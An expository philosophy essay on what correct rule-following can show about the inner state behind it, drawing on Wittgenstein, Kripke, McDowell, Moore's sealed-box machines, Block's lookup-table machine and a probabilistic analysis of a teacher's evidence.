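# Inferring understanding from correct rule-following: what behaviour can and cannot show about the state behind it

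## The pupil who adds 2, and the state we suppose behind the performance

Philosophers use the term "rule-following" for a group of problems about what it is to grasp a rule and act on it. The rule may be from arithmetic ("add 2") or a game, or it may be the standard for using an ordinary word such as "blue". People mostly judge one another's grasp of rules from performance. A teacher reads a page of sums and concludes that the child understands addition. The teacher infers a state of the child from what the child wrote, and takes that state to explain the sums. The philosophical problem is what justifies this inference, and how much a correct performance can support. The problem arises for any performer, including a machine.

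### The pupil at 1000

Most of the modern discussion starts from an example that Wittgenstein (1953) built up in two stages in *Philosophical Investigations*, a posthumous book of numbered remarks. In §143 a teacher wants a pupil to write down series of signs according to a rule, starting with the natural numbers in decimal notation. The pupil first copies, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand, and then has to go on alone. He may write the figures in no order at all, or he may make a systematic mistake and write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. In the second case, Wittgenstein says, we are almost tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. If the pupil finally gets the series right, Wittgenstein thinks nobody can state how far he must continue it before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system.

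By §185 the same pupil has learned to obey orders of the form "+n", and the teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil says that he thought this was what he was meant to do, and that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is useless, since he got all of those right. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally takes "+2" the way other people would take an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, then in sixes, with the step growing by 2 after every thousand. He compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from fingertip to wrist.

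Wittgenstein does not claim that this happens in schools. He says outright of a neighbouring case that he is not speaking from experience and only wants the reader to accept that it might happen. His purpose in using the example is still disputed. Ginsborg notes in *Wittgenstein on Going On* that commentators disagree about whether the aberrant pupil threatens the ordinary understanding of rules, or only certain philosophical myths about it.

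One thing the case brings out is quite elementary. "Add 2" has a next step for every number, however large, and a pupil writes for a finite time. Further testing would have caught this particular pupil, but it would not have removed the difficulty. Had the teacher gone on to 2000, there would still have been a rule that agrees with "add 2" up to 2000 and departs from it afterwards, and the same holds for any stopping point one likes. Nor do the rivals have to contain an explicit break. The formula 2n gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four terms. So does

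2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

because the added product is zero when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4. At the fifth term the product is 24, and the series jumps to 34 where "add 2" gives 10.

Philosophers call this condition underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. The hypotheses need not be equally believable. A teacher who has seen a thousand ordinary children has good reason to expect 1002, even though the page of numbers alone fits both hypotheses.

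The best-known rival rule comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke defined a function, "quus", as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Addition and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 but quus gives 5, because the second line of its definition applies whenever either number is 57 or more. If someone has never worked with numbers that large, all his past answers fit both functions. If he has, we can raise the threshold, because a finite person always leaves some numbers untried, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out.

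A quus-like rival is any rule that agrees with the intended rule on every case observed and differs on some other case. There is no end of such rules. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (2010), Croom lists variants of quus that give 6, 7 or 8 above the threshold, and imagines a child, Jones, who has done every small sum correctly and then answers 7 to 67 + 92, insisting that this is how the rule continues. The rule the pupil took from his lessons is a quus-like rival of "add 2". Kripke asked whether any fact about a person settles which function he meant, which is a more radical question than whether his sums reveal it.

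### Accord and guidance

A pupil acts in accord with a rule when he produces what the rule requires, for whatever reason. Given the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and the rule "add 2", the continuation 12, 14, 16 is in accord and 13, 19, 20 is not. Anyone who knows the rule can check this without knowing anything about the writer. A pupil is guided by a rule when he produces what it requires because he grasps the rule. A pupil who copies 12, 14, 16 from his neighbour acts in accord with "add 2" without being guided by it.

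John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), an essay on ethics that also discusses Wittgenstein's example, relies on a similar contrast in conduct. A lioness defending her cubs acts as courage would require, but McDowell thinks people call her courageous only loosely, because she acts from instinct. A kind person acts kindly because the situation requires it, and is aware that it does.

He also gives an arithmetical case. Someone adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1002, 1004, as everybody expects, but he feels dissociated from what he is doing. He no longer feels that he is going on in the same way, and it seems to him as though mere habit has taken over from his reason. The numbers are all correct, so a reader of the page could not tell that anything had changed.

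Someone can also appear to be guided by a rule without following one. Wittgenstein describes a man who runs one point of a pair of compasses along a given line while the other point draws a second line. As he goes, he opens and closes the compasses, apparently with great precision, watching the first line the whole time as if it determined what he did. Onlookers find no regularity in the opening and closing, and they cannot learn his way of following the line. The man looks guided, and may feel guided, but Wittgenstein denies that the line is a rule for him, and remarks more generally that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule".

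Guidance, then, takes more than correct output and more than a feeling, though how much more is contested. Martin Kusch, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads Kripke as asking for a mental state that "guides and instructs" the speaker. She must be able to refer to the state to justify her answer, and it must also justify the way she usually arrives at the answer. A state that merely caused her to write 125 would not meet this high standard. But even the modest definition includes a "because", which leads people to look for something behind the performance. The accord is visible on the page, but if the pupil wrote 12 because he grasped the rule, it seems natural to ask what his grasping it consisted in, and to expect the answer to be a state he was in at the time.

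### What "a state of understanding" might be

The phrase covers at least three things, which Wittgenstein largely separates in his remarks between the two stages of the example.

One candidate for the state behind the performance is a conscious experience. Suppose A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches and tries to find the law of the series. At some point B says "Now I can go on!" His understanding seems to have appeared at that moment, but various things may have happened. B may have tried out formulas and hit on n² + n − 1, or noticed the pattern in the differences (4, 6, 8, 10). He may just have had the feeling "that's easy", or he may have had nothing to report and simply written 41. None of these is common to all the cases, and the formula could occur to somebody who did not understand it. Understanding also doesn't last in the way an experience does. A pain can have lasted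 without a break since yesterday, but it is strange to ask whether someone has understood a word continuously since yesterday, or whether a chess player knows the game only while he is making a move.

A second candidate is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The pupil has it even while asleep, if it is true that he would write 1002 when asked. Wittgenstein observes that the grammar of "knows" is close to that of "can" and "is able to". Similarly, he takes a teacher's claim to have known all along that 1002 comes after 1000 to mean something like "if anyone had asked me, I would have said 1002". He compares this to saying, of a man who never fell into the water, that one would have jumped in after him. Ability and disposition are closely related but not quite the same, since a person who is able to add may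 still be disposed to make mistakes when tired.

Then there is the state of an inner apparatus, perhaps of the brain, by means of which one explains what the person does. Wittgenstein attaches a condition to talk of this kind. There ought to be two separate ways of telling that the apparatus is in the state: from what it does, and from a knowledge of its construction quite apart from what it does. With a clock one can read the dial and one can also open the case. (His text applies the word "disposition" to the state of the apparatus. In the debate that followed Kripke the word usually stands for the tendency itself, and the two are worth keeping apart, because very different mechanisms can produce the same tendency.)

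Correct answers are instances of the disposition, but they are at most effects of the apparatus, and they can occur with or without the experience. A person who says that correct answers "show understanding" could mean any of the three, or could be switching between them. The imaginary opponent in Wittgenstein's §§146–147 seems to want all three at once. He holds that understanding is a state that gives rise to the correct use, as an apparatus might. He is as sure of which series he means as one is of a present experience. He also thinks it does not matter how far he has written the series out, so the state has to reach as far as a disposition would, and further.

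### Clockwork and rails

McDowell describes this composite idea to attack it. In *Virtue and Reason* he argues that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows about how to act. He expects resistance from readers who think that acting consistently must mean following a universal principle that one could in theory write down. So he looks at a case that plainly has such a principle, the "+2" series, and asks what people suppose is involved in understanding it.

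They tend, he says, to imagine a psychological mechanism that, lapses of attention aside, produces the right numbers as reliably as clockwork. On this picture, anyone who takes the writer to be complying with the instruction has already postulated a mechanism beneath the behaviour, much as one might postulate a physical structure beneath the visible motions of an inanimate object. An observer who sees the pupil write 2, 4, 6, 8 concludes that a grasp of "add 2" inside him must be producing the numbers, just as someone who sees a clock's hands move concludes that there must be gears.

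This is more than a figure of speech, because in this picture the mechanism is responsible for every correct application, including those no teacher will ever ask for. Those who hold the picture also treat mistakes as mechanical failures, so a slip at 348 counts as a fault in the machine's running, not as evidence that it was built to do something else. "The pictured state" means the inner state conceived in this way. It is not simply a state of the brain. McDowell allows that a scientist might have a good argument, based on a physiological mechanism, for expecting one train of behaviour over another.

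A mechanism could run reliably and still run wrongly, so reliability alone does not amount to grasping a rule. The picture therefore has a second part, which McDowell takes from Wittgenstein's question about where people get the idea that the beginning of a series is a visible stretch of "rails invisibly laid to infinity". On this view, when someone comes to grasp a rule, his mental wheels engage with rails that exist objectively, whatever habits and reactions human beings happen to share. McDowell's example is platonism about numbers, the doctrine that numbers exist independently of anyone's thinking about them. It would then be right to write 1002 after 1000 even if every human being found it natural to write 1004.

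McDowell returned to the picture two years later in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), where he argues against philosophers who hold that moral statements express attitudes instead of beliefs that can be true. In the passages Croom quotes, McDowell describes the mechanism and the rails as "two interlocking components" and contends that doubt about the mechanism should spread to the rails. Croom explains that without independently fixed rules, the psychological mechanism would have nothing to grasp, and without the mechanism, people would have no way to grasp the rules. In this picture, the rails make 1002 the correct number for the pupil to write, and the mechanism leads him to write it.

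McDowell thinks this construction is a myth, and that people never have sufficient grounds for supposing the mechanism in it. He accepts the everyday explanation that the pupil knows how to extend the series, sees that he has got to 1000, and so writes 1002. Marie McGinn, writing on McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein, shows how much depends on distinguishing the rails from this common-sense explanation. It is not obvious that he manages to do so. Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, places him between two extremes: that our own reactions settle what a rule requires in each case, and that reality settles it with no contribution from us. Dodd argues that McDowell ends up too close to the first.

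Dodd discusses what makes a given step correct. A separate question about evidence would remain even if everyone agreed that 1002 is correct and why. Before the pupil reached 1000, his teacher was confident that he understood, and could point to a page of right answers. Did the teacher reach that confidence by inferring a hidden state, as the comparison with clockwork implies? If so, what on the page favoured the state that leads to 1002 over one that leads to 1004?

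## How a hidden physical mechanism is inferred from what it does

People routinely infer clockwork from the movement of a clock's hands, and they are usually right. Knowing why that inference is so reliable helps in deciding whether a teacher makes a similar one about a pupil. The physical case also has an exact theory, which can be used to calculate how much testing a conclusion needs.

### A watch with the case closed

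*The Evolution of Physics*, a popular book by Einstein and Infeld from 1938, compares the physicist to a man trying to understand a watch he cannot open. He sees the face and the moving hands and hears the ticking. If he is ingenious, he may think of a mechanism that would produce everything he observes, but he can never be quite sure that no other mechanism would. Einstein and Infeld add that he cannot even imagine what it would mean to compare his picture with the real thing. They are describing physics as a whole. A real watch is a more useful example here because it can be opened and the guess checked against the mechanism inside.

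Suppose the man notices that the minute hand goes round twelve times while the hour hand goes round once. He could explain this by proposing that a pinion with 12 teeth turns a wheel with 36, and that a pinion with 10 teeth, on the same shaft as that wheel, turns another wheel with 40. The first pair of gears divides the speed by three and the second divides it by four, so together they divide it by twelve. If he said only that something in the case makes the hands move in that ratio, he would be right, but he would just be describing the hands again.

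The gear hypothesis is better because the man can describe the mechanism without mentioning the motions it explains, derive new motions from it, and check it by some means other than watching the hands.

The independent description matters most, because without it there is no hypothesis to test. Someone who had never seen a dial could understand what teeth and shafts are, and the man could be wrong about them even though he is right about the hands.

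Once he fills in the rest of the mechanism, he can make predictions that go beyond the observation about the twelve turns. If a mainspring drives the gears, the watch will stop after a day or two unless somebody winds it. If a balance wheel with a steel hairspring regulates them, a strong magnet held against the case will upset the timekeeping. A battery-driven quartz watch needs no winding and usually ticks once a second, while a wound watch ticks several times a second. A failed prediction is harder to interpret because, as Einstein and Infeld say of physics, an experiment tests a whole system of guesses together. If the magnet has no effect, the watch may have no hairspring, or its hairspring may be made of some other alloy.

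The separate check is to take the back off and count the teeth. Wittgenstein's condition on talk of an inner apparatus requires the same thing. The man may find the 12, 36, 10 and 40 teeth he predicted, or he may find 8 teeth driving 32 and 10 driving 30. Both arrangements give a ratio of exactly twelve, so he could not have told them apart by watching the hands. An inference can be reasonable without this check. Einstein and Infeld's physicist never gets it, yet they expect his picture to become simpler and to explain more and more of what he observes.

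### Moore's sealed boxes

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore formalized the problem of the closed watch in his paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (a *Gedanken* experiment is a thought experiment). An experimenter presses buttons on a sealed box, reads its display, and tries to work out what kind of machine is inside.

The machines in question are finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite set of states, a finite set of possible inputs and a finite set of possible outputs. It begins in some state, and two rules then fix everything it does:

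next state = δ(present state, input);
output = λ(present state, input).

In Moore's own version, the output depends only on the present state. The version above, in which the output also depends on the input, is equivalent apart from a delay of one step, and it makes the counting easier. In both versions the machine's only memory is its state, so the past can affect its future behaviour only by determining its present state.

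Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out a machine from all possible machines. For any machine and any finite series of inputs, even with different inputs tried on several copies, there are other machines that would have produced the same outputs. Some further experiment would tell these machines apart from the original.

One can prove this by building the rival. Suppose the experiment on the original machine, S, lasted for k inputs. The rival contains a copy of S and a counter that advances by one with each input. For the first k inputs it gives the same outputs as S, and at input k + 1 it gives a different one. The rival is still a finite-state machine, since each of its states combines a state of S with a reading of the counter. One more input would distinguish this rival from S, but a rival with a longer counter would still match S at that input.

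This is the same problem as the pupil at 1000, except that the rival is now a machine that somebody could build. It needs extra states to keep count, and the later it departs from S, the more of them it needs. An experimenter who knows that the box has at most n states can therefore rule out every rival that would need more than n.

Moore showed that a limit of this kind makes a finite test sufficient, at least for machines in which every state can lead to every other. There are only finitely many ways to fill in the two rules for n states, so the experimenter has a finite list of candidates to eliminate. If he can restart the box whenever he likes, he can work out how long the test must be by comparing two candidate machines. He puts all their states, at most 2n, in one group. He then splits the group wherever one input would reveal a difference between two states, then wherever two inputs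 in a row would, then three, and so on. If a round splits nothing, no later round will either, so each round adds at least one group until the splitting ends. There can be at most 2n groups, so it ends within 2n − 1 rounds. Two machines with at most n states each will therefore differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs if they ever differ, so it is enough to try every sequence of that length.

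The ability to restart the box is an advantage. Moore proved that, for some machines, an experimenter with the complete diagram but only one copy of the box cannot find out which state it started in. Suppose a box has three states, A, B and C, and every button press leaves it in A. Button 0 gives the same output from A and B but a different one from C, while button 1 gives the same output from A and C but a different one from B. If the box starts in A, pressing 0 leaves B as a possibility and pressing 1 leaves C. Either press puts the box in A, so pressing the other button afterwards gives no further evidence of where it started. The final state is easier to find. For a known machine with n states that all differ in behaviour, Moore showed that n(n − 1)/2 inputs always suffice. A. A. Karatsuba reduced this to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 and proved that some machines need that many.

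### An adder and a late mistake

A serial binary adder is a good machine to try this inference on. It reads two binary numbers one column at a time, from the right, and writes one digit of their sum for each column. Its only state is whether it is carrying a 1 from the previous column.

| Present state | Column 0, 0 | Column 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Column 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | writes 0, no carry next | writes 1, no carry next | writes 0, carry next |
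| Carry | writes 1, no carry next | writes 0, carry next | writes 1, carry next |

To add 6 and 3, which are 110 and 011 in binary, the machine starts with no carry. The right-hand column is 0, 1, and it writes 1. The next column is 1, 1, so it writes 0 and goes into the carry state. The third column is 1, 0, and because of the carry it writes 0 and stays in the carry state. The last column is 0, 0, and because of the carry it writes 1. The answer is 1001, which is 9.

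The adder needs at least two states, because the right digit for the column 0, 0 is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. Two are enough for numbers of any length, though Moore's own version needs four because the state must also hold the digit on display. So a very small mechanism can produce the right digit in columns that nobody will ever reach, if it doesn't break down.

A rival that gets the first 100 columns right for all numbers, but column 101 wrong for some, needs at least 100 states. If it has N states, it and the adder have N + 2 together, so by the same splitting argument any difference in their output must appear within N + 1 columns. The rival needs this many states because they are its only way to keep track of how many columns it has processed before the error.

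An experimenter who knows that a box has at most ten states can stop testing at eleven columns. Each column can hold any of four pairs of digits, so there are 4¹¹, or 4,194,304, sums to try, which a computer could do very quickly. If the box gets them all right, it adds numbers of any length correctly, so a finite test has supported a conclusion about infinitely many cases.

The experiment could identify the machine only because the experimenter already knew that it had no more than ten states. He cannot have learned this from the outputs, because by Moore's theorem some machine with more states would have produced the same outputs, whatever they were. If he does know the limit, he knows it from independent evidence about the mechanism, such as the size of the box or the parts that went into it.

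Even then, the experimenter has established only what the box would do, which in the terms used for the pupil is a disposition. He has learned rather little about the apparatus, since eight of ten states could do nothing useful and the parts could be relays or brass wheels.

### A lock in the adder

A sufficient test can also be too long to run. Moore's example is a machine that works like a combination lock. Such a machine could be a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp. In each state, one button moves the box a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. The lamp lights only when someone completes the combination. If the combination has k presses, the lock needs k states, and there are 2ᵏ possible combinations.

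Someone who doesn't know the combination has to try the possibilities, and each press can complete at most one. In the worst case, it takes at least 2ᵏ presses to tell a lock with a combination of k presses from a dummy whose lamp never lights. That is about a million presses when k is 20 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when k is 100. At a billion presses a second, the longer search would take about 40 trillion years, although entering the right combination would take only a hundred presses.

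The same device can be built into an adder. The box has a secret sum of 100 columns. As long as the columns someone enters match the secret ones, the box moves along a chain of 100 states and writes the correct digits. At the first mismatch, it still writes the correct digit but switches permanently to the ordinary two-state adder. If all 100 columns match, it writes one wrong digit, and after that it adds correctly. This box has 102 states, and its secret could be any of 4¹⁰⁰ sums, roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

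The box with the lock in it computes a quus-like rival of addition that is much harder to detect than quus. Kripke's quus function is wrong for nearly every pair of large numbers, so a few large sums chosen at random would expose it. Random testing generally works well against rivals that are often wrong. A box that errs on one sum in a hundred has less than a one per cent chance of getting through 500 random sums without an error. The box with the lock would almost certainly get through a billion random sums of 100 columns.

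Anyone who opened the case would discover in an afternoon that the box is more than an adder. An adder needs two states, and this box has a chain of a hundred more that only wait for one particular sum. Inspecting the inside matters because, when one of the possible mechanisms works like a lock, it can settle in practice a question that outputs could settle only in theory.

Moore's result might apply to a pupil, who is finite too, but a test based on it would be far too long to carry out. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if each is counted as either on or off, the limit on the number of states is 2 to the power of 86 billion. A teacher relies instead on a belief that children don't contain locks, which she did not get from the page of sums.

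### Block's table

Consistently correct answers do not guarantee that a system works by the mechanism one would expect. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that converses perfectly well but, he argued, has no intelligence at all. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block argues against a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation. He first improves the proposal by removing the judge, since human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist with a few tricks based on key words, and it was so convincing that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could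 define a "sensible" reply without circularity. Finally, he replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, since a paralysed person, or an intelligent person who has decided to act stupid, has the capacity without the disposition. On the resulting view, intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

Block then describes his machine. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and stores in the machine each string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence.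 When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

The machine has the capacity the definition requires, since it has a sensible reply to everything. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of it in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

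Block accepts that a system can be intelligent even if it works very differently from a human brain. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose psychology turns out to be quite different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism, as he defines it, commits him only to the claim that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, and his example is searching a stored list.

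Block uses a chess example to answer the possible objection that he has merely given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time and does brilliantly against both, but it turns out that he has been copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as evidence of Jones's talent, without changing the meaning of any word. People already accept that a performance can mislead them about its source.

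Block's main objection to the machine is that its processing is too simple, not that its answers are copied from its programmers. He says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy from. He admits that he cannot say what richer processing intelligence would take, so his argument depends on readers agreeing that the machine is unintelligent, as most probably do. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This view requires a flaw in the machine's behaviour, and Block has tried to rule out any such flaw. He argues that a table could control a robot as well as a teletype, because sense organs that deliver a limited amount of detail can have only finitely many possible input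 histories in a given time.

### The size of the table

One objection is that nobody could build such a machine, and Block's own figures support it. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

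Block mentions a much smaller design that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so the total falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still too many to store. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles, so even with one particle for each entry, the tree would run out of material at the interrogator's sixth sentence.

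Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculates a stricter physical limit in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), where he asks how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of nature. He shortens his earlier estimate, which was based on the age of the universe, by accounting for the time information needs to travel across so large a store. The limit he reports in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a few seconds at most, hardly leaves time for one exchange, and he says it assumes only the laws of physics.

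Block had already answered the objection from size, though some of his answers are stronger than others. He suggests that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case a table could fit into a space the size of a head. This is speculation, and the argument doesn't depend on it. He also suggests making the machine smaller by restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by combining a smaller tree with tricks like Weizenbaum's, since real people also get bored, lose track and ramble. He concedes that these measures only delay the explosion in size, and if Shieber's calculation is right, they would have to delay it a great deal.

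His main answer is that the size is irrelevant, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence is. If intelligence is nothing but the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity would have to be intelligent, including things that could never exist. One coherent description of an unintelligent thing with that capacity is therefore enough to refute the definition. In the same way, a triangle with unequal sides would refute the definition of a triangle as a figure with three equal sides, even if nobody could draw one.

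This seems right about the definition, as one attempt to repair it shows. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by some method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. The amendment excludes the table, but it also makes intelligence depend on how the replies come about, which is what Block had been arguing for. Block adds that the amended definition faces a dilemma. If the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine may qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not.

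The size limit does support the inference that people actually make. A judge who has talked to a machine for an hour can be certain that it isn't looking up the whole conversation, because the table it would need is too large to exist in the universe. Shieber grants, in a short article on the same dispute, that intelligence does not follow logically from passing the test. He argues that the test can still reveal the further conditions that Block and others insist on, if one settles for something less than logical proof. This brings his position closer to Block's than it first appears. The judge combines the replies with a fact about physics to infer how the machine processes them, much as the experimenter inferred the hidden mechanism of his box knowing that it had at most ten states. In both cases, the limit is known from something other than the observed behaviour.

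Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) replaces conversation with a much simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A person in a closed room is given the numbers and must answer by following a book of instructions. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but one that explained how to add the columns could be quite short. The carry from one column to the next is never more than 19, so a machine that read a whole column at a time would need only twenty states. If the answers are consistently right for numbers a visitor picks at random, the book cannot be a list. Levesque concludes that even this simple behaviour is impossible without the appropriate mental qualities. The arithmetic supports a more modest claim, that the room must contain some compact procedure.

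It doesn't follow that the procedure is addition. The size limit excludes only mechanisms that are too big, and a quus-like rival can be small. The adder with the lock has 102 states and would fit on a fingernail. Compactness doesn't guarantee intelligence either, if Block is right about another of his examples. In that example, a computer uses a complete theory of a person's neurons to calculate what that person would say next. It could keep going for a year with the same equipment it needed for an hour, so the objection from size would not apply to it. Block thinks it, too, would lack thoughts of its own, but he admits he has only sketched the argument, and many people who agree with him about the table would not agree with him about this computer.

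## The argument that the pictured state always exceeds its evidence

The man with the closed watch learned something by supposing that there were gears behind the dial, and the experimenter with the sealed box could vouch for its answers to infinitely many sums once he knew how many states it had. In "Virtue and Reason", McDowell argues that a teacher gains nothing comparable by supposing a psychological mechanism in her pupil. He credits the argument to Wittgenstein. He claims that the evidence for the pictured state never establishes it, and that postulating the state does nothing to support what the teacher goes on to expect of the pupil. The second claim matters more, because many reasonable beliefs go beyond their evidence.

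### From a finite page to an "idle" state

McDowell writes the argument as continuous prose. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Whatever a person does to show that he understands "add 2", he will have produced at most a finite part of the series. This holds even if he says "Look, I'm adding 2 each time".
2. That evidence is compatible with his diverging from the series later, for instance by writing 1004 after 1000.
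3. If he did diverge, and nobody could bring him to admit a mistake, this would show that the pictured state had not been guiding him earlier either.
4. The evidence is therefore always compatible with the absence of the pictured state. The state "always transcends the grounds on which it is allegedly postulated".
5. The teacher can no more find the state in her evidence than she can find the future numbers there. If she reasons from the evidence to the state, and from the state to the numbers, the detour gives her no extra confidence. Postulating the state is an "idle intervening step".

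The spoken sentence in step 1 doesn't prove which rule the pupil means, even though he seems to be reporting the rule itself, because he might use the words "adding" and "2" as the pupil at 1000 uses "+2". The philosopher Simon Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, makes this point with Kripke's example. Suppose a man would have said yesterday that x + y is always greater than either number, and that 57 and 68 are no exception. That doesn't prove he meant addition, because he may have understood "exception" in an equally odd way.

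Step 3 is the doubtful one. A clock that keeps time for a year and then jams had a working mechanism all year. Similarly, a pupil could grasp "add 2" until a stroke takes the ability away. He could also change his mind, since, as Blackburn remarks, there is nothing improper in deciding to use a sign by a different rule from yesterday's. McDowell's proviso about admitting a mistake covers neither possibility. Wittgenstein's pupil differs because he insists that he has been going on in the same way all along, and if we believe him, he was never following "add 2".

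The argument does not need step 3 in its current form. Step 4 follows as long as someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8 could from the start have been following a rule that leads to 1004, and the numbers on the page are consistent with that.

McDowell says in a footnote that he does not even mean to suggest that people really understand the supposition that such a thing might happen, and he refers to a 1965 essay by Barry Stroud on Wittgenstein and logical necessity. This is in slight tension with step 2, which asks the reader to suppose exactly that, but the two may be compatible. Step 2 needs only a description of a pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, which is easy to give. It is much harder to understand a person to whom this simply is adding 2, in everything he does with numbers.

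### Whether this is only scepticism

A natural objection is that this is just inductive scepticism about other minds, the old doubt about whether observed cases ever justify expectations about unobserved ones. That doubt has no special connection to rules. The objector may add that he at least knows, in his own case, that his behaviour will not depart from the rule.

The first of McDowell's two answers is that the argument applies to one's own case as much as to anyone else's. When the pupil diverges at 1000, it suddenly seems to him that everyone else is out of step. McDowell asks us to imagine the same pupil saying beforehand that he, at least, could be sure of himself. He would presumably have been sincere, and looking harder into his own mind would not have helped him.

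The second answer is that the argument isn't sceptical. The teacher is confident that her pupil will write 1002, and McDowell doesn't want her to worry that the pupil will write 1004. He wants to change her idea of what her confidence rests on. In the picture, it rests on a mechanism she has inferred from the page, but McDowell thinks it rests on ways of responding that human beings share.

Blackburn, writing about Kripke, describes a use of sceptical arguments that fits this second answer. A philosopher starts from the ordinary conception of some kind of fact, and a sceptic shows that, if the conception were right, nobody could tell when the fact obtains. If people plainly can tell, the better conclusion is that the conception was wrong, not that nobody can tell. The sceptic's argument then helps show what the fact is like. Blackburn gives Hume's treatment of causation as an example.

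Applied to the pupil, the argument would be that teachers know what their pupils will write, but couldn't know it if their knowledge had to pass through the pictured state, so it doesn't pass through that state. The second premise is the weak point, because people learn about hidden things from incomplete evidence all the time, as the watchmaker does. Putting numbers on the teacher's confidence helps show whether her case is different.

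### Ten correct answers

Let E be the teacher's evidence, M the pictured state, and C the pupil's next correct answer. If M guarantees C, then any situation in which M is present is one in which C occurs. There may also be situations in which C occurs without M. So

P(C given E) = P(M given E) + P(C without M, given E),

and therefore P(C given E) is at least as great as P(M given E). The teacher cannot reasonably be more confident that her pupil is in the state than that he will write 1002. If she thinks 1002 only 90 per cent likely, she has no right to be 95 per cent sure of the state.

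The teacher therefore cannot first become sure of the state and then use that certainty to support a more doubtful prediction, which seems to favour McDowell. But the same inequality holds for every theory and everything it entails. An astronomer cannot be more confident of her theory of gravity, together with the positions she feeds into it, than of the eclipse she derives from them. She may still expect the eclipse only because she has the theory, since the inequality compares two amounts of confidence and leaves open how she arrived at either.

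Suppose the teacher considers three hypotheses about a pupil who is about to do some addition. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that he is following addition, 0.001 to the hypothesis that he is following a quus-like rule that differs from addition only on some sum she isn't going to set, and 0.099 to the hypothesis that he is guessing, which would make him right one time in a hundred. He need not know that he is guessing. Blackburn points out that a sceptic does not have to name a rival rule, since a person might feel exactly as if they were being guided by a rule when there is no rule behind the feeling.

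The pupil now gives ten correct answers. The teacher revises the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying it by the chance of ten correct answers under that hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of these products. The chance is 1 for both addition and the rival. For the guesser it is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

| Hypothesis | Before any answer | After one correct answer | After ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
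| Addition | 0.9 | 0.9978 | 0.9989 |
| Quus-like rival | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Guesser | 0.099 | 0.0011 | about 10⁻²¹ |

The ten answers eliminate the guesser, and the first contributes most to that result. The odds of addition against the rival remain 900 to 1 after the test, and a thousand more answers of the same sort would not change them.

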